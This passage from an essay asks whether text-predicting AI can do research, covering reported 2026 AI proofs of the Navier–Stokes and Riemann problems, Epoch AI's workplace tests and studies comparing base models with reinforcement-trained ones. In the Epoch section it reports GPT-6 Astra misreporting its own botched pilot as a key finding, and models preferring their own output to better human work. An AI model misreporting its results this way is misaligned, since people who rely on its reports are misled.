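Forecasts could also do harm if researchers stopped running experiments that models predicted would fail. Luo and colleagues point out that a confident forecast may reflect a gap or an error in the literature, and that running the experiment could then lead to a breakthrough. If nobody ran it, later models would train on literature with the same gap or error.

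Researchers also cannot build on forecasts as they build on results, because even a well-calibrated forecast can be wrong. If a conclusion depends on five independent forecasts, each with an 82 per cent chance of being right, all five will be right only 37 per cent of the time. Experiments can also reveal problems that nobody thought to ask about. InternetUA's *ШІ наближає "інопланетну науку"* (2026) ("AI brings 'alien science' closer") describes 384 chemistry experiments that a Google model helped to plan and chemists then checked. Most of the first experiments failed because two of the starting materials were incompatible, which neither the chemists nor the AI had noticed.

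## AI systems that do research, and what prediction contributed

AI systems now produce major mathematical results as well as forecast them. Between September and November 2026, they settled two of the most famous open questions in mathematics.

The Navier–Stokes problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. It concerns the flow of fluids. For a fluid of constant density, the main equation is

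∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f

where *u* is the fluid's velocity, *p* its pressure divided by its density, ν its viscosity and *f* an outside force. Mathematicians had wondered for about ninety years whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach unlimited speeds in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. In the flow it describes, a vortex spirals inwards, shrinking and speeding up. The terms for acceleration, pressure and viscosity become huge, but they cancel so precisely that the force *f* stays smooth.

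About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours. They ran on an unreleased model and could use tools and message one another. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) ranked the proof as the most important by an AI model so far, by a significant margin.

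Ten weeks later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the function

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

which mathematicians extend to complex numbers for which the sum itself has no value. Apart from the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the hypothesis states, every zero of this function has a real part of exactly one half. The zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

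Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper. A computer check doesn't show that a program proves the intended statement, so volunteers compared its theorem with a version of the hypothesis that number theorists had already vetted. Several independently written checkers then accepted the proof, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day after its release. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that other Anthropic staff and Claude had shortened the proof to about 76,000 lines within five days.

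In May, an OpenAI model refuted Erdős's conjectured limit on how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model found an infinite family of arrangements that exceed the limit, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. In October, OpenAI released 706 less famous results at once, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

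### What the people contributed

People still chose the problems. OpenAI's staff started on the Millennium problems after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two of them. For the Navier–Stokes problem, they asked some groups of agents to prove that fluids always flow smoothly and others to disprove it. Nearly 100 agents then solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. The staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents to it from other problems, and passed useful insights between groups.

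The rumour was about Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematics professor at New York University. They had worked on related problems for almost a year, using both Claude and OpenAI's Codex. According to a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on the drafts they had put into Codex and got no answer. OpenAI denies that its staff or agents saw the work. It thinks data from the pair's use of its products probably didn't help improve its models, but can't rule this out. A model that had learned from those drafts would have needed less ability to find the proof. But OpenAI's proofs differ greatly from the pair's, and for fluids without viscosity the results differ too.

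Alpöge supplied the starting point for the work on the Riemann hypothesis. In a statement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he describes combining two ideas that worked in a simpler setting and guiding the work to a similar situation for the primes. He says Claude then "far outpaced" him. For a sum over prime powers up to a number X, for example, Claude suggested chaining together √X copies of a construction called a theta lift. Alpöge expected this one suggestion to astonish other mathematicians.

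An earlier attempt by Claude on the hypothesis had failed, but Anthropic reports that it unintentionally produced a new result about the zeta function. Claude offered to write up the result and recommended that a human number theorist check it.

### Laboratories and offices

The results in laboratory science are less dramatic, and the best-known ones didn't come from language models. AlphaFold, which helped earn its creators a Nobel Prize, predicts protein structures and was trained on structures that experimenters had measured. Adam, a laboratory robot from the 2000s, studied yeast genes. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, calls it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge through its own cycles of hypothesis and experiment. Adam represented competing hypotheses in formal logic, chose experiments that would distinguish between them, ran the experiments,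 and revised the probability of each hypothesis. A machine can therefore do some research without predicting human text, though this doesn't show whether predicting text would be enough.

Language models have since taken over some of Adam's tasks. A 2023 system called Coscientist connected them to web search, code and laboratory equipment, and used them to design and perform chemistry experiments. King argues that the remaining problem is to integrate such components, but also thinks that people are still better at judging which questions matter and have a better tacit understanding of experiments. Laboratory work is also slow, and plants in a greenhouse trial would grow very little in the 88 hours that the agents spent on Navier–Stokes.

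Models also fall short on research that needs no laboratory. Epoch AI tests them on tasks from its own staff's work, such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics, and marks their output as it would an employee's. Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that none of six recent models met the standard for staff on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre.

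On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives an example from an earlier round, in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about those models' abilities.

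Epoch AI's choice of tasks makes the overall result look somewhat worse than it is. It had dropped one task, making a basic chart, because a model could usually do it acceptably in one try. Removing such tasks makes it more likely that models will fail all the rest. Even so, the pilot experiment shows a weakness that the mathematical results don't. GPT-6 Astra misread its own experiment, and it had no automatic check to catch the mistake. A computer check would reject a proof with a comparable mistake, and the agents would have to try again.

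### A forecast of a long dispute

RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (June 2025) predicted that experts would disagree for several years about whether AI's ideas were new or important, and that it would be hard to tell how much credit a model deserved. It also predicted that pure mathematics would be the easiest field for AI discoveries, because computers can verify proofs, but said an indisputable breakthrough was unlikely to come soon.

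RAND was right about mathematics but, like most forecasters, too pessimistic about the timing. In October 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao suggested that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Expert forecasters gave a 10 per cent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Mowshowitz also shows a Claude forecast of a 0.05 per cent chance of a proof within a 40-day window. A model can evidently help make a discovery that its own forecast would have rated almost impossible.

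People now argue mostly about the value of these discoveries. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people understanding, which this one hasn't. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page explanation with the help of three AI systems, but it still relies on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove.

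RAND had also set a higher standard than correctness. It thought the best evidence would be a new concept that people could understand once someone explained it, and then build on. Nobody can yet say whether the Riemann proof contains one. But finding a correct proof is part of research, even if others need years to explain it, so the result is evidence that an AI system can do that part.

### What else goes into these systems

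It is much harder to say how much text prediction contributed. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI attributes the model to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. OpenAI hasn't said how it trained the stronger model that solved Navier–Stokes, only that training was still going on and that the agents switched to a newer version during the project.

The agents could also run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They produced about 130 billion tokens of output for the Navier–Stokes proof, as much text as 13 million papers of 10,000 tokens each. That is about 15 per cent of the amount of academic text in Olmo 3's pretraining mixture. The tokens would have cost about $6.5 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which Willison used to estimate the cost of the whole effort.

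Some evidence suggests that training on a broad range of text helped. According to eWeek, the model that refuted Erdős's conjecture in May was a general-purpose reasoning model, not one trained specifically for mathematics. Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* sorts the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof covered the equivalent of 12 fields, and 29 per cent of the links between its steps connected different fields. Both figures were higher than for the other four proofs, three of which people had found without AI. Zador compares the search for a proof to the computer Deep Blue's search through chess moves, and argues that only an AI trained on the literature of every field could search all the fields at once.

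Zador, who isn't a mathematician, made the map automatically, and a proof of 17 million lines has more room to cover many fields. An AI system with web access can also look up results that it didn't learn in training. But the literature can contain combinations that nobody has discovered. King describes how, in 1986, Don Swanson connected articles on fish oil and blood viscosity with articles on Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder of the circulation. No publication had linked fish oil to the syndrome before. A model that has learned to predict both kinds of article has the information needed for such a discovery. Abreu and colleagues' experiments suggest that it will often fail to combine that information unless it can reason in writing, a skill that reinforcement learning improves.

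### Comparing base models with trained ones

Researchers can separate the stages of training in smaller models whose base versions are public. The usual measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if a model gets it right at least once in *k* attempts, as in the test of talkie's programs. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of solving the problem is

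pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a test has ten problems, and a base model has a 5 per cent chance of solving each one on any attempt. After reinforcement learning, the model solves six of them on 90 per cent of attempts each, but never solves the other four.

| Attempts per problem | Base model, % solved | After reinforcement learning, % solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 54 |
| 10 | 40 | 60 |
| 100 | 99 | 60 |

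The trained model is the better choice for a single answer, but the base model can solve problems that the trained one can't, if someone can pick out the right attempt.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. They tested models on mathematics, programming and questions about images. With one attempt per problem, the models trained by reinforcement learning did better, but with many attempts the base models caught up and usually overtook them. The base models also gave fairly high probabilities to the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made models more likely to produce solutions they could already write, but narrowed the range of problems they could solve. Training a model on worked solutions from a stronger model did widen that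 range.

When a model gets many attempts at each problem, lucky guesses can inflate its score, especially if every answer is a short number. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read some of the base models' reasoning on hard problems and found valid solutions. Luck is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a random program almost never passes a set of tests.

*Spurious Rewards* (2025), by Shao and colleagues, gives even more striking evidence that ability can be present before reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized for mathematics, with random rewards. Its score on competition problems rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with 29 when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model must have improved by using something it had already learned. Random rewards did little for models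 from other families. Qwen's developers had also included a lot of machine-written mathematics in its training text, so even its base version had learned from more than human writing.

Changing how a base model's answers are sampled can also achieve much of what reinforcement learning does. Low temperatures favour the most probable next token, which can lead a model into a poor line of reasoning. Suppose a model starts a proof with step A 60 per cent of the time, followed by one of six equally likely continuations, all wrong. The other 40 per cent of the time it starts with step B, always followed by the same correct continuation. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of starting with A rises to 69 per cent. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) instead raised the probabilities of whole answers to a power. Squaring them here gives each wrong answer a weight of 0.01 and the right one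 0.16, so the model would produce the right answer 73 per cent of the time.

With a higher power, the method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on competition mathematics from about 50 to 75 per cent, close to the 79 per cent the model reached after reinforcement learning. On a programming test, the method did slightly better than training the model on mathematics with reinforcement learning. It needs a lot of extra computation for each answer, but doesn't change the model's parameters or use rewards.

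### Evidence that later training adds something

In other experiments, training produced gains that the starting model couldn't match even with many attempts. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) suspected that earlier studies had stopped training too soon and used too few kinds of problem. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and following instructions. Its single-attempt score on logic puzzles rose by about 55 percentage points. On some tasks that the starting model failed on every attempt, the trained model succeeded nearly every time.

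The gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest. On some mathematics tests where the starting model had already done well, the trained model did better on single attempts but not over many attempts, as Yue and colleagues would expect. The starting model had already learned from reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a larger model trained with reinforcement learning, so the experiment didn't start from a pure text predictor.

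In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested more precisely what a model could gain from reinforcement learning. They taught a model invented operations on strings of letters. One might reverse a word and another double its last letter, so applying them in that order to "plant" gives "tnalpp". Reinforcement learning on pairs of operations taught the model to carry out longer sequences it had never practised. Practising single operations did not, and neither did training the model on its own correct answers to the same pairs. The model had therefore gained a new, general ability to chain operations it already knew.

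In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Neubig and Yue found conditions under which each view is right. They trained small models from scratch on computer-generated reasoning problems, so they knew everything the models had seen. Reinforcement learning increased the number of problems a model could solve, given 128 attempts at each, only when the model practised on problems slightly harder than those pretraining had covered. Practising on problems it had already mastered added little, and it couldn't learn from problems that were much too hard. Reinforcement learning could also extend a skill to a new kind of setting, but only if pretraining had included a few examples of that setting, around 1 per cent of the text.

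The dispute is therefore partly about how many attempts to allow. A base model gives every sequence of tokens some probability, however small, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any proof. Suppose a base model has learned from prediction to write every step of a 100-step proof, but gets each one right only half the time. It would need about 10³⁰ attempts to write the whole proof, which is too many to be practical. If later training raised its success rate to 99 per cent per step, more than a third of its attempts would succeed.

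This supports a weaker form of the argument from prediction. Text prediction may give a model most of the knowledge and reasoning steps it needs for research, but not the ability to complete a long piece of research in any practical number of attempts. The experiments can't establish how far this applies to the systems of 2026, because they used much smaller models on problems with known answers. Nobody outside the companies can test the base versions of the models behind the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs. A direct test would give such a base model the same tools, checkers and number of tokens as the finished model had.

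### Fields without automatic checking

Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded. After the Riemann proof, Yudkowsky argued in a post that Mowshowitz quoted that the same methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Williams says the ability behind the proof may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. Both could be right if few other fields have such tests.

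A greenhouse trial is a slow test. Suppose a model needs feedback on 100,000 attempts. If a program can check each attempt in ten seconds, 100 computers can finish in under three hours. A greenhouse with room for 100 treatments would need 1,000 seasons. In some branches of chemistry and biology, laboratory robots could shorten the wait by running many small experiments at once.

Developers can use rewards that are easier to obtain, but these are less reliable. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the known outcomes of earlier studies. This greatly improved its choices between rival research ideas, but records of earlier studies leave out many failures. Kumbhar and colleagues used AI judges to score research plans that nobody carried out. If AI judges rate AI output above better human work, as the models in Hong's study did, rewards based on their scores could make a model's research worse.

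Making many attempts also helps less in these fields. In the ten-problem example, the base model solved 99 per cent of the problems in 100 attempts because the right answers could be identified. If a researcher had to pick one of the 100 attempts at random, it would be right 5 per cent of the time, the same as a single attempt. A model therefore depends more on what it learned from text for work such as choosing questions or interpreting an ambiguous experiment, and the written record leaves out much of how researchers do these things.
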